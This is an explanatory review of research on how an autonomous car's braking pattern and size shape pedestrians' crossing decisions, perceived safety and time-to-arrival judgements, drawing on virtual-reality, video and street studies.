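# How Braking Behaviour and Vehicle Size Affect Pedestrians' Sense of Safety Around Autonomous Cars

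## The crossing decision and how researchers measure it

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself without human control. When an AV approaches someone waiting at a kerb with no traffic light, that person has a few seconds to judge from its movement and appearance whether it will stop. The vehicle's braking and size both affect that judgement. Much of the experimental work on these two factors dates from 2016 to 2023.

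In December 2024, *Washington Post* technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler described stepping onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, looking at approaching driverless Waymo taxis, and waiting to see whether they would stop. They often drove straight past. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports more than a dozen such cases in one week. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars use "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, in determining whether to stop. Because Fowler held back until a car slowed, it was less likely to slow for him.

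Where there is no traffic light, the law may still determine who goes first. Under the British Highway Code's *Rules for pedestrians (1 to 35)*, other traffic "should give way" to a person crossing or waiting to cross at a junction. Drivers do not always give way in practice. Schwartz and Gronier (2025), in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, cite observations at a zebra crossing without lights, where 46% of pedestrians waited until the vehicles had stopped, 18% waited until they slowed and 2% walked out without waiting. In the other 34% of cases, the vehicles did not give way at all. Habibovic, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) note in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* that road users fall back on non-verbal communication when speeds are low and priority is unclear. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual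 Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, found 31 virtual-reality (VR) studies published between 2010 and 2020. All of them used a crossing without signals, and only one added a signalised crossing for comparison.

### What the missing driver removes

Pedestrians can check whether a human driver is looking at them, nodding or waving. This habit can persist with driverless cars. One participant in *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a Korean VR study, reported waving and trying to make eye contact even though the car had no driver.

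It is less clear how much pedestrians lose. In an online survey by AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, 66% of people said they try to make eye contact before crossing. The researchers then showed them photographs of an approaching car at distances from 5 to 30 metres, in nine kinds of light. At 15 metres, viewers answered 91% of the time that they could not see where the driver was looking. A car travelling at 20 mph covers 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, which AlAdawy and colleagues consider a shorter gap than most people will accept for crossing. People who cross ahead of a moving car have therefore normally decided before they can see the driver's face. Drivers also rarely give deliberate signals. In another study that Schwartz and Gronier cite, fewer than 1% of drivers flashed their lights or sounded the horn to let someone cross, and about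 4% made a hand gesture.

Participants viewed photographs of only one model of car, on their own screens, and the timing argument does not cover people who wait until the car has almost stopped, when it is a few metres away. But even at 5 metres, 60% of responses were "I can't see". Across all distances, viewers who named a direction were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eye contact may reassure people late in an encounter, but it can seldom be the basis for their decision to cross.

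That leaves the vehicle's own motion and whatever designers add to its exterior. A **movement cue** is motion that conveys intent, such as braking or drifting away from the kerb; the literature calls it implicit communication. An **external display** uses lights, symbols or text to state the vehicle's intention, and is usually abbreviated to eHMI, for external human–machine interface. Papers differ on what separates implicit from explicit communication. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a review, defines explicit communication by purpose, as what the sender does intentionally to convey a message. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, distinguish the two by effect, calling a signal implicit if it changes the sender's own movement and explicit if it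 does not. The second definition suits AVs better, because an engineer may program a car to brake early so that pedestrians will notice.

### Braking

Yielding means slowing or stopping to let the pedestrian go first, and a vehicle can do it in many ways. Braking onset is how far away the vehicle is, in distance or time, when it starts to slow. The braking rate, or deceleration, is how much speed it loses each second, in metres per second squared (m/s²). Smoothness describes how that rate changes during the manoeuvre. Pedestrian researchers use "stopping distance" to mean the gap between the stopped vehicle and the person.

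Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, separated some of these in a VR experiment. Their car braked evenly over 28 metres, hard then gently, gently then hard, or in an emergency stop over 8 metres. With each pattern, it stopped either 2 or 5 metres from the pedestrian, which made eight versions.

Onset and rate are much harder to pull apart, for a reason in elementary physics. A car that brakes at a constant rate from speed *v* to zero has an average speed of *v*/2 on the way, so covering the braking distance *d* takes 2*d*/*v* seconds. Dividing the speed lost by that time gives the deceleration:

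a = v² / (2d)

A car travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) needs a deceleration of about 2.1 m/s² to stop within 30 metres and about 4.1 m/s² to stop within 15 metres. The required deceleration doubles when the stopping distance is halved and quadruples when the speed is doubled. A car that starts braking late must therefore brake harder to stop at the same place.

The experiment by Tian and colleagues includes this dependence. Their simulated car approached with a time to arrival of 3 or 6 seconds, meaning the time until it would reach the pedestrian if it kept its speed. It braked at once in the early condition, but held its speed for 1.5 or 3.4 seconds before braking in the late condition. It always stopped 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian.

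| Time to arrival at start | Starting speed | Early braking | Late braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 25 km/h | 1.32 m/s² | 3.05 m/s² |
| 3 s | 40 km/h | 2.00 m/s² | 4.36 m/s² |
| 3 s | 55 km/h | 2.69 m/s² | 5.72 m/s² |
| 6 s | 25 km/h | 0.62 m/s² | 1.55 m/s² |
| 6 s | 40 km/h | 0.96 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| 6 s | 55 km/h | 1.31 m/s² | 3.14 m/s² |

The late braking rate is more than twice the early one in every row. If pedestrians dislike the late version, comparing the two columns cannot show whether they dislike its lateness, its harshness, or both. An experimenter can separate the two by letting the car stop further away, easing off the brake partway, or changing the starting speed, but each of these also changes something else the pedestrian can see.

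The same formula applies to the pedestrian's decision. *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap* models that decision as a judgement about how hard the car would have to brake. In this model, a crossing is safe if gentle braking would stop the car in time and dangerous if only hard braking would.

### Vehicle size

"Size" also covers width, height, length and vehicle type. Width and height determine how much of the view an approaching vehicle fills. Height also raises the windscreen, and some participants in *Gentlemen on the Road* felt less safe because the large vehicles were too tall for eye contact. Length is mostly hidden from the front, but a long vehicle takes longer to clear the crossing. People also recognise vehicle types such as buses and lorries, and have expectations about their weight and brakes.

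Few experiments vary these one at a time. A typical study swaps a small car for a truck, which changes all of them at once, along with the shape of the front. Tran and colleagues had to sort vehicles by type rather than by measured dimensions, counting one- and two-seaters as small, five-seaters as medium, and buses, shuttles and trucks as large. Only three of their 31 studies varied size. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (Che, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared small and large platoons, or lines of autonomous trucks travelling close together. Pedestrians may respond to the whole line as much as to any one truck.

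Vehicle size could influence the decision through perception or fear. People tend to judge that a larger object will arrive sooner (the size-arrival effect), and pedestrians also rate larger vehicles as more threatening, as *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* notes. The fear has a basis in statistical reviews, cited by Che and colleagues, in which a pedestrian struck by a heavy vehicle was 40 to 50% more likely to die than one struck by a passenger car. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) projected 6,732 US pedestrian deaths for 2025 in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026). SUVs and pickups account for more than half of US pedestrian deaths, according to GHSA, though that share also depends on how common such vehicles are.

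### What researchers measure

**Willingness to cross** is how ready a person is to step out in front of the vehicle. The simplest measure is a rating. Some researchers have participants hold down a button for as long as they would cross, or move a slider between "not willing" and "totally willing", which shows when they change their minds as the vehicle approaches. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a video study of headlight signals, participants pressed a key to cross. In other studies, participants actually walk. Tian and colleagues used a room at the University of Leeds with a street projected on its walls and floor, and tracked each person's position 120 times a second.

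When participants walk, researchers can also measure gap acceptance, the decision to cross in the time or distance available before the vehicle arrives. Che and colleagues recorded waiting time and post-encroachment time, a measure of the safety margin left after the crossing. Tian and colleagues recorded how far away the car was when the person set off, rather than the time remaining, which would not have been comparable because the car's approaches took different amounts of time. Someone who sets off at a greater distance has not necessarily been more careful, because a car 6 seconds from arrival is 42 metres away at 25 km/h and 92 metres away at 55 km/h. Some researchers also track head turning, which shows that people are checking the traffic. In *Agreeing to Cross*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) found that pedestrians looked at the approaching cars in more than 90% of crossings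 without signals.

**Perceived safety** is how safe the person feels in the encounter, as distinct from the actual risk of being hit. Bellet and colleagues asked participants to rate it from 0 ("totally unsafe") to 100 ("totally safe") after each approach. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) defines it more broadly, adding general feelings about AVs and a comparison with human-driven cars. A person could therefore score high under one definition and low under the other.

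**Trust** is the pedestrian's expectation that the vehicle will behave as needed, in this case that it will stop. Overtrust is more trust than the vehicle's actual behaviour warrants. Researchers have no standard way to measure trust. Tran and colleagues found that some studies used a single rating item, while others used a variety of incompatible questionnaires.

Willingness to cross, the feeling of safety and the expectation that the car will stop can differ, although Xiao and colleagues describe willingness to cross as a surrogate for the feeling of safety. A person with plenty of time can cross without expecting the car to stop. In the trials by Tian and colleagues where the car never braked, more than half of the participants crossed when it started 6 seconds away. People can also expect a car to stop and still wait. When the car was 3 seconds away at a steady 25 km/h, 65% of early judgements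 were that it was stopping, yet hardly anyone crossed ahead of a non-braking car at that gap.

People answering questions about trust can also be thinking of a different car from the one being studied. Tran and colleagues describe a study in which people who recognised the vehicle as automated reported more trust in automation but no greater intention to cross, perhaps because they were imagining a better future AV. People can also feel safe because they misperceive the situation. In the experiment by Bellet and colleagues, older participants rated the safety of the emergency stop at 5 metres at 67, compared with 51 among younger participants, but they rated it far lower when they sat inside the car and felt the braking.

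The evidence on whether trust predicts crossing is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a VR experiment with 20 people in Leeds, in which trust and perceived risk had no significant association with crossing decisions, and an online survey of 589 people in China, in which people with higher trust were more willing to cross. The survey had far more power to detect a link. However, it measured both trust and willingness by questionnaire, and people's tendency to give consistent answers could have strengthened the association.

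The findings depend partly on the method. Perception tests measure what people can detect, without asking them to cross. Videos show many people identical vehicle approaches, but the viewers don't walk. Simulators let people walk, but there is no physical danger, and Tran and colleagues cite evidence that people take more risks in VR than on a real road. Staged encounters use a real car, usually at modest speeds and with few repetitions. Surveys and interviews record what people believe influences them, but the eye-contact photographs suggest that these beliefs may be mistaken. Street records capture real behaviour, but researchers don't control the vehicle's braking or size, so causes are hard to isolate.

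### Significance and effect size

A difference is **statistically significant** if a difference at least that large would be unlikely when the factor has no effect, by convention less than 5% likely (*p* < 0.05). **Effect size** is how big the difference is. With enough trials, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

The headlight study by Xiao and colleagues reports both statistical significance and effect size. With the car at constant speed, participants chose to wait in 50% of trials when the lit area was large (322 of 640) and 44% when it was small (279 of 640). The difference is statistically significant, but the effect size, φ (phi), is only 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Faster light animation raised waiting from 39% to 55% (φ = 0.16), and the time available before the car arrived had the largest effect (φ = 0.24). By the usual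 rule of thumb, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium, so even the largest of these effects is modest. The 1,280 trials also came from just 40 people, and the test treats every trial as independent, which probably makes the *p*-values too small.

Studies that compare average ratings more often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Another common measure is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

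A non-significant result from a small sample is weak evidence of no effect. One of the three VR studies of vehicle size found no difference in crossing behaviour, but Tran and colleagues point out that it had few participants.

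## How people judge an approaching vehicle's size, speed and braking

As a vehicle approaches, its image in the pedestrian's eye grows, slowly at first and then very quickly. The image's size depends on both the vehicle's size and its distance, so a distant truck can form an image as large as that of a small car nearby. How fast the image grows also depends on the vehicle's speed. Psychologists have worked out what information the growing image contains and tested how people use it.

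### Looming and time to arrival

The visual angle is the angle that the vehicle takes up in the person's view. For a vehicle of width *W* at distance *Z*, it is roughly *W*/*Z* radians, provided the vehicle is much further away than it is wide. **Looming rate** is how fast this angle grows. For a vehicle travelling at speed *V*:

looming rate ≈ WV / Z²

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the looming rate. Dividing the visual angle by the looming rate gives a quantity called **tau** (τ):

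τ = (W/Z) ÷ (WV/Z²) = Z/V

Tau is the angle a vehicle takes up in a person's view, divided by the rate at which that angle grows. The vehicle's width cancels out of this ratio, leaving distance divided by speed, which is the time to arrival. A person who could sense tau would know when the vehicle would arrive without knowing its size, distance or speed.

Take a car 1.7 metres wide and a truck 2.5 metres wide, each 30 metres away and travelling at 40 km/h:

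| | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Visual angle | 3.2° | 4.8° |
| Looming rate | 1.2° per second | 1.8° per second |
| Tau | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |

The truck reaches the car's looming rate of 1.2 degrees per second when it is still about 36 metres, or 3.3 seconds, away. A pedestrian who will not cross once looming passes a fixed rate would therefore want a gap about 0.6 seconds longer in front of the truck than in front of the car. One who used tau instead would treat the two vehicles alike.

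Looming also depends on speed. A vehicle of width *W* and speed *V* that will arrive in time *T* is at distance *VT*, so its looming rate is *W*/(*VT*²). If two equally wide cars will arrive at the same moment, the faster one is further away and looms more slowly. People who relied on looming would therefore accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars.

Pedestrians accept shorter time gaps when a car approaches faster. In *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* (Petzoldt, 2014), 53 students watched clips of a car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h and said whether they would have crossed. Each clip cut to a blank screen 1 to 5 seconds before the car would have arrived. The average accepted gap was 3.57 seconds at 30 km/h and 2.98 seconds at 50 km/h, a ratio of 1.20. If pedestrians used a fixed looming threshold (a set rate at which the car's image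 expands), the ratio would be 1.29, the square root of 50/30. The threshold therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly and its size approximately. Distance alone fits the results less well, because it predicts the same accepted distance at both speeds, whereas the accepted distance rose from 30 to 41 metres.

The same students watched the clips again and pressed a key when they thought the car would have arrived. They gave longer estimates for the faster car. When Petzoldt measured each gap by the person's own estimate instead of the true time, the difference in gaps between the two speeds almost disappeared (3.80 and 3.70 seconds). It seems that people try to judge by time but misjudge it. In a second experiment, with real footage and both younger and older groups, the same adjustment reduced the effect of speed but did not remove it.

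Computer models of crossing explain the speed effect differently. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) includes "looming aversion", which treats the vehicle's growing image as a threat in itself. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) assumes that people make the best decision they can with imprecise vision.

*Modeling Time-to-Collision Judgments as Bayesian Estimation* (Oberfeld-Twistel, 2026) attributes the speed effect to expectations. In its model, people perceive a car's speed and distance as weighted averages of the values shown and those seen earlier in the session. They then estimate arrival time by dividing perceived distance by perceived speed. If earlier cars averaged 40 km/h and the weights are equal, a car at 60 km/h seems to travel at about 49 km/h, because the model averages on a logarithmic scale. This makes the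 car seem to arrive later. But a faster car with the same time to arrival is further away, so people also underestimate its distance, which makes it seem to arrive sooner. The averaging must therefore affect speed more strongly than distance to produce the speed effect. The averaging of distance also helps explain why people commonly overestimate short arrival times and underestimate long ones. Oberfeld-Twistel fitted the model to data from a virtual environment and found that it needed averaging for both speed and distance. The model's inputs are distance and speed, so it does not yet account for any effect of vehicle size.

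The choice of measure can also hide the effect of vehicle size. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) uses relative looming rate, the percentage by which the image grows each second. This equals 100 divided by tau, so it is 37% per second for both the car and the truck above. Unlike looming rate itself, it cannot account for any extra caution that a wide vehicle provokes.

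### Judging whether a vehicle is braking

Tau also carries information about braking. If a vehicle keeps its speed, tau falls by one second every second, so its rate of change is −1. If the vehicle brakes at rate *D*, its speed falls along with its distance and tau shrinks more slowly. Differentiating *Z*/*V* gives:

rate of change of τ = ZD/V² − 1

If the vehicle brakes evenly to a stop exactly at the observer, *D* is *V*²/(2*Z*), as before, and the rate of change is −0.5. Any value above −0.5 means that the present braking, if it continues, will stop the vehicle short of the observer. Values between −1 and −0.5 mean that the vehicle is slowing, but not by enough. For a car 30 metres away at 40 km/h:

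| Braking rate | Rate of change of tau | What happens if braking stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Arrives at 40 km/h |
| 1.0 m/s² | −0.76 | Arrives at about 29 km/h |
| 2.1 m/s² | −0.5 | Stops at the observer |
| 4.1 m/s² | 0 | Stops 15 m short |

Vehicle width also cancels out of tau-dot, the rate at which the time to arrival changes, so in theory pedestrians can judge a truck's braking as easily as a car's. But when a vehicle will stop only just short of them, pedestrians get little sign of this until late. For a stop 2.5 metres short, as in the Leeds experiment by Tian and colleagues, tau-dot is −0.46 with 30 metres of braking left and −0.38 with 10 metres left, and it reaches 0 only with 2.5 metres left. Engineers can help pedestrians recognise the stop sooner by having the car brake harder at the start or stop further back.

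People appear to use both a car's visible deceleration and their expectations of its behaviour to judge whether it is stopping. Tzigieras (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, modelled these judgements using data from the Leeds participants. A model that used only signs of deceleration matched the average judgements fairly well, but fitted poorly when the car kept a constant speed. A second model, which assumed that people expect the driver or AV to do whatever benefits it most, captured most of the effects of speed and timing but was less accurate when the car was close to stopping. Combining the two gave a near-perfect correlation with the average judgements, and the combined model also predicted the results of a second experiment with new speeds and manoeuvres. Tzigieras proposes that people rely on expectations while the vehicle is far away and on its visible deceleration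 as it gets closer.

People are poor at seeing changes of speed, which is a good reason to use expectations at a distance. Wögerbauer, Hecht and Wessels (2023), in *Camera–Monitor Systems as An Opportunity to Compensate for Perceptual Errors*, note that people predicting when an accelerating object will arrive tend to assume it keeps the speed it had when it went out of sight, so they expect it too late. In *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, feedback after every trial did not correct the error. Wessels and Oberfeld, in *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, reduced it with a simple signal that the vehicle was accelerating. These experiments concern vehicles that speed up, but if people make the same assumption about a braking car, they will expect it too early and may wait when they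 could safely cross.

### The size-arrival effect and the size-speed bias

In 1991, the psychologist Patricia DeLucia showed that larger simple geometric shapes seemed to arrive sooner than smaller ones, which is called the size-arrival effect. In one case reviewed in *Effects of Size on Collision Perception and Implications for Perceptual Theory* (DeLucia, 2013), people expected a large, distant object to hit them before a small, near one, even though the small one would have hit first. A vehicle's size would make no difference if people judged arrival by tau alone. DeLucia concludes that they combine tau with rougher cues. One of these is relative size. A larger image usually means a nearer object, but it can also come from a large object farther away.

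The effect also appears with vehicles. In *The Perception of Arrival Time of On-coming Vehicles at an Intersection*, Caird and Hancock (1994) had people in a driving simulator judge when an oncoming vehicle that had vanished from view would arrive. They expected larger vehicles to arrive sooner. In *Motorcycle accident risk could be inflated by a time to arrival illusion*, Horswill, Helman and colleagues (2005) showed students footage of real traffic and found that they expected motorcycles to arrive later than a car or a van. Both experiments tested people in the role of drivers, but pedestrians waiting at a kerb make much the same visual judgement.

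The size-arrival effect depends on the task. DeLucia, Braly and Savoy (2021), in *Does the Size-Arrival Effect Occur With an Active Collision-Avoidance Task*, used a virtual-reality headset to show participants objects moving towards them. The effect appeared when participants pressed a button to mark the expected collision and when they chose which of two objects would reach them first, but not when they had to duck out of the way. People duck at the last moment, when the object is near and its image is growing fast. A pedestrian choosing a gap in traffic is judging a vehicle that is still tens of metres away and whose image is growing slowly, which is closer to the conditions in which the effect appeared.

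Another illusion, the size-speed bias, works in the opposite direction, making large objects seem slower than small ones moving at about the same speed. The psychologist Herschel Leibowitz observed it in aircraft in 1985 and suggested that it also makes drivers misjudge trains at level crossings. Clark, Perrone and Isler tested this in 2013 and found that a train had to travel at 85 to 93 km/h to look as fast as a car at 80 km/h. However, the train was faster in more than half of the trials, so participants who tried to give each answer equally often would have produced the same result.

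The two effects seem to conflict. If a truck looks slower than a car at the same distance, it should also seem to arrive later. Petzoldt (2016), in *Size speed bias or size arrival effect*, tested both effects with the same kind of video clips. Thirty-nine students watched pairs of one-second clips, one showing a car and the other a truck or a train. In one block they judged which vehicle was faster, and in the other which would arrive first.

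The size-speed bias was strong, as the truck and the train had to travel well above the car's 90 km/h to look equally fast (*d* = 1.33 and 0.86, respectively). Participants showed no size-arrival effect. They expected the truck to arrive later than a car with the same time to arrival (*d* = 0.60), and their judgements of the train showed no significant bias.

Petzoldt suggests viewpoint as the explanation. In the classic experiments the object came straight at the observer, whereas these clips also showed the vehicle's side. Eye-tracking by Clark's group indicates that people watching a long vehicle look further back from its front, which could make it seem slower and later to arrive. That does not explain why the truck produced at least as large a bias as the train, which was far longer. The vehicles in the clips also travelled at 60 to 120 km/h, with at most 2.4 seconds left before arrival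 in the arrival task, so the clips resembled a level crossing more than a city street. A pedestrian at the kerb sees a distant vehicle almost head-on, which favours the size-arrival effect.

### Optics or threat

In *Time to Arrival Estimates, (Pedestrian) Gap Acceptance and the Size Arrival Effect*, Petzoldt, Ngoc and Bogda (2017) investigated whether perception or fear makes people wary of large vehicles. Twenty-seven students watched animated clips of a truck, a bus, a van, two cars and a motorcycle approaching at 30 or 50 km/h. Each clip lasted 2.4 seconds and ended 1.6 to 7.2 seconds before the vehicle would have arrived. All the students did both tasks, each with 96 trials. In one they pressed a key when they thought the vehicle would arrive, and in the other they said whether they would have crossed. Afterwards they rated how large, dangerous and threatening each vehicle was.

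If the size-arrival effect explains caution around large vehicles, both tasks should follow the size of the vehicle's image. Petzoldt and colleagues measured the visual angle of each front, predicted a pattern of responses from it, and correlated each person's actual responses with that prediction. The averages were:

| Response | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated arrival time | 0.61 | 0.40 |
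| Accepted gap | 0.44 | 0.34 |

All four correlations differ significantly from zero. In general, students expected the larger vehicles to arrive sooner and wanted longer gaps in front of them. The analysis covers only 21 people because the other six refused every gap in front of the truck or the bus, which made it impossible to calculate their average accepted gap. These six were the most wary of large vehicles, so leaving them out probably makes the effect of size on crossing look smaller than it was.

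The motorcycle was an exception. Although it was by far the smallest vehicle, students wanted a longer gap in front of it than in front of either car at 50 km/h, and than in front of one of the cars at 30 km/h. This is possibly because they rated only the truck as more dangerous and threatening than the motorcycle. Ratings of size followed the visual angle closely (0.88), but ratings of threat (0.54) and danger (0.30) followed it less closely.

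This is evidence that threat matters, but it comes from one vehicle, which also differs from the others in shape and in how people expect its rider to behave. Among the four-wheeled vehicles, threat rose with size, so the data cannot show whether the students were responding to size or threat. Fear can also distort the arrival estimates, so they do not measure the effect of the vehicle's image alone. *The role of arousal in the estimation of time‐to‐collision of threatening stimuli* (Li, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in earlier experiments expected threatening things to reach them sooner than harmless ones. A truck could therefore seem to arrive early because its image is large, because it is frightening, or both. To separate these explanations, Petzoldt and colleagues propose teaching people new associations between particular vehicles and danger, so that threat can vary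 while size stays the same.

A French driving-simulator study comes close to this by holding size constant. Mathieu, Bootsma and colleagues (2017), in *Judging arrival times of incoming traffic vehicles is not a prerequisite*, built a model car and a model motorcycle with identical outer dimensions, and a double-sized version of each. Fourteen drivers judged when the vehicles would reach a junction. They expected the double-sized vehicles to arrive sooner, mainly when the true time was 2 or 3 seconds. They also expected cars sooner than motorcycles of the same size, mainly at 1 or 2 seconds. Size and vehicle type therefore each affect arrival estimates when the other is held constant. If these drivers found motorcycles as threatening as the German students did, the effect of type does not fit a simple threat explanation.

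When the same 14 people drove through a gap in a line of these vehicles, size and type had much smaller effects, which did not match the biases in their arrival-time estimates. Mathieu and colleagues conclude that drivers do not control their approach by repeatedly estimating arrival times. This result may apply only partly to pedestrians, because a driver can keep adjusting speed all the way to the junction, while a pedestrian can hurry or step back but commits to much more with the first step.

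Car size also affects people who actually walk. In *Putting Up a Big Front*, Klatt, Chesham and Lobmaier (2016) placed 60 young adults at a virtual zebra crossing. Eight car models approached one at a time at 50 km/h without stopping, and participants had to cross at the latest moment they considered safe. Half of the cars had "dominant" fronts, which people in an earlier study had rated as angry and hostile, and half had friendly ones. Each group contained two larger and two smaller cars.

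Participants set off 0.08 seconds earlier in front of the larger cars, the time it takes the car to travel about a metre. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and is about what looming would predict for cars of slightly different widths. On average, participants set off when the car was about 2.4 seconds away, and a car 5% wider would reach the same looming rate about 0.06 seconds earlier. A dominant front made people set off earlier only if the car was large. Klatt and colleagues suggest that the smaller cars' fronts were too small to influence people at the distance where they decided, which averaged 34 metres. They also suggest that participants may have trusted the drivers of large, dominant cars less, which would be a weaker explanation if the car had no driver.

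In a second task, participants estimated the speed of passing cars, averaging 43.5 km/h for the larger cars and 46.9 km/h for the smaller ones, which again shows the size-speed bias. They also judged the dominant cars to be slightly slower than the friendly ones. People therefore allowed more room for the cars they considered slower, so exaggerated speed cannot explain their caution. The size-arrival effect still could, because Klatt and colleagues did not ask when the cars would arrive, and a large car can look slower even though its image grows faster.

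### Vehicle sound

Trucks also tend to be louder than small cars, and people expect louder vehicles to arrive sooner. In *The effect of vehicle sound power on auditory time-to-collision estimation* (2026), 22 people wearing headsets that showed an empty street stood in a ring of loudspeakers. They heard a car approach at 10, 30 or 50 km/h until the sound cut out, and pulled a trigger when they thought the car would reach them. Raising the sound by 10 decibels, which makes it seem about twice as loud, shortened the average estimated arrival time from 2.73 to 2.00 seconds.

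Much of that difference came from contrast. Estimates for loud and quiet cars differed by 1.17 seconds when the cars were mixed together, but by only 0.29 seconds when they came in separate blocks. In the first block, before anyone had heard both versions, the loud and quiet groups did not differ significantly, although with 11 people in each group the test could reliably detect only a very large difference. According to the same paper, nobody has measured whether the size-arrival effect also depends on contrast. Klatt and colleagues presented their cars in random order, so some of their size effect could come from seeing large cars soon after small ones. Real traffic offers the same contrast, though a street where most vehicles are large may not offer it.

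Sound matters less when people can see the car. In an earlier experiment by the same group, loudness had about half as large an effect, in standardised terms, when participants could also see the vehicle. Oberfeld, Wessels and Büttner (2022), in *Overestimated time-to-collision for quiet vehicles*, still warn that people expect quiet vehicles to arrive later than they do. The engine sound of a conventional car also helps people notice that it is accelerating. Wessels, Kröling and Oberfeld (2022), in *Audiovisual time-to-collision estimation*, found that the sound of electric cars helped less, and that adding an artificial warning sound only partly made up the difference. Many AVs are electric, so a large one may look imposing but sound like a small car. Most experiments on vehicle size leave sound out or hold it constant, so they do not show how people respond to that combination.

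### Gap acceptance in ordinary traffic

Studies of ordinary traffic generally find that road users want more room in front of larger vehicles. Most of these studies concern drivers, who accept shorter gaps in front of cars than in front of commercial vehicles, and the shortest in front of motorcycles. There is less evidence on pedestrians. Petzoldt and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Himanen and Kulmala, in which pedestrians crossed less often in front of larger vehicles, and a 2005 study by Das, Manski and Manuszak, in which people required larger gaps in front of longer vehicles. Das and colleagues explained this by the "expected cost of an accident", which is higher with a bus than with a rickshaw. Street data cannot confirm that explanation, because a bus also looks bigger and makes more noise.

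Studies in India have looked instead at the safety margin, the time between a pedestrian clearing a point on the road and the next vehicle reaching it. Kadali and Perumal (2013), in *Pedestrians' Safety Margin (PSM) for Unprotected Road Crossing*, measured 1,008 margins from video of a busy road in Hyderabad and recorded whether each vehicle was heavy, a car, a two-wheeler or a three-wheeler. Their final regression kept the size of the gap, the pedestrian's walking speed and age, and whether the pedestrian used a "rolling gap", crossing lane by lane through small openings in the traffic. It did not include vehicle type. Rolling cut the margin by about half a second, while each extra second of gap added about 0.27 seconds. Kadali and Vedagiri (2016), in *Proactive pedestrian safety evaluation at unprotected mid-block crosswalk locations*, extended the work to eight crossings and found that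 rolling and changing speed partway across both reduced the margin.

These results do not contradict the laboratory findings, because a safety margin is different from an accepted gap. If people wait for longer gaps in front of trucks, the truck's effect appears in the gap size, which the Hyderabad regression already includes as a predictor. Vehicle type would then help predict the safety margin only if people also crossed differently within gaps of the same length. The coding may also have hidden an effect, because Kadali and Perumal coded heavy vehicles as 0, cars as 1, two-wheelers as 2 and three-wheelers as 3. This order does not follow size, since a three-wheeled taxi is larger than a motorcycle.

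## Simulator and video experiments on how a car slows down

In a simulator or video, researchers can delay a car's braking while keeping its starting speed and distance the same, whereas those who film traffic in places such as Hyderabad cannot control how vehicles brake. Tian and colleagues' 2023 experiment in Leeds is the most detailed of this kind, with a driverless car that braked at rates from 0.62 to 5.72 m/s².

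### Crossing on the gap or waiting for the stop

Thirty adults aged 20 to 67 stood beside the projected street, a single lane 4.2 metres wide with no marked crossing. A white panel hid the road to their right. When they turned their heads, the panel vanished and a blue saloon with an empty driver's seat approached. Participants twice faced each of the 18 combinations of speed, time to arrival and braking (early, late or none), and were told to walk as they would in everyday life.

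When the car yielded from 6 seconds away, people mostly crossed at one of two moments. Some set off almost immediately, and others waited until the car had stopped or was about to. Tian and colleagues drew the line between these groups at the distance where signs of braking start to become clear. The table shows how many of the 60 trials in each condition ended in an early crossing:

| Starting speed | No braking | Early braking | Late braking |
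|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| 40 km/h | 36 | 43 | 33 |
| 55 km/h | 37 | 44 | 44 |

The differences between the three columns are not statistically significant. People crossed early about as often in front of a car that would never stop as in front of one already slowing down. When the car started 3 seconds away, almost nobody crossed early, whatever the car did. Early crossers therefore seem to base their decision only on the size of the gap.

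Early braking still lengthened their safety margin by about 0.86 seconds compared with a car that kept its speed. Late braking gave them no extra margin, since the car had usually not begun to slow when they set off.

The timing of braking did affect people who let the first opportunity to cross pass. They tended to wait for a complete stop when the car braked late, but more of them stepped out while it was still rolling if it braked early. On average, they set off when the early-braking car was 0.78 metres further away than the late-braking one, a small difference given that the car always stopped 2.5 metres short.

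Pedestrians who start crossing when the car is farther away do not necessarily start sooner. From 55 km/h and 6 seconds away, the early-braking car took 11.7 seconds to stop and the late-braking car took 8.3 seconds. Someone who steps out when the early-braking car is 0.8 metres from its stopping point does so about 10.6 seconds into the approach, more than two seconds after the late-braking car would have stopped. Early braking makes the car easier for waiting pedestrians to trust while it is moving, but it may not shorten their wait.

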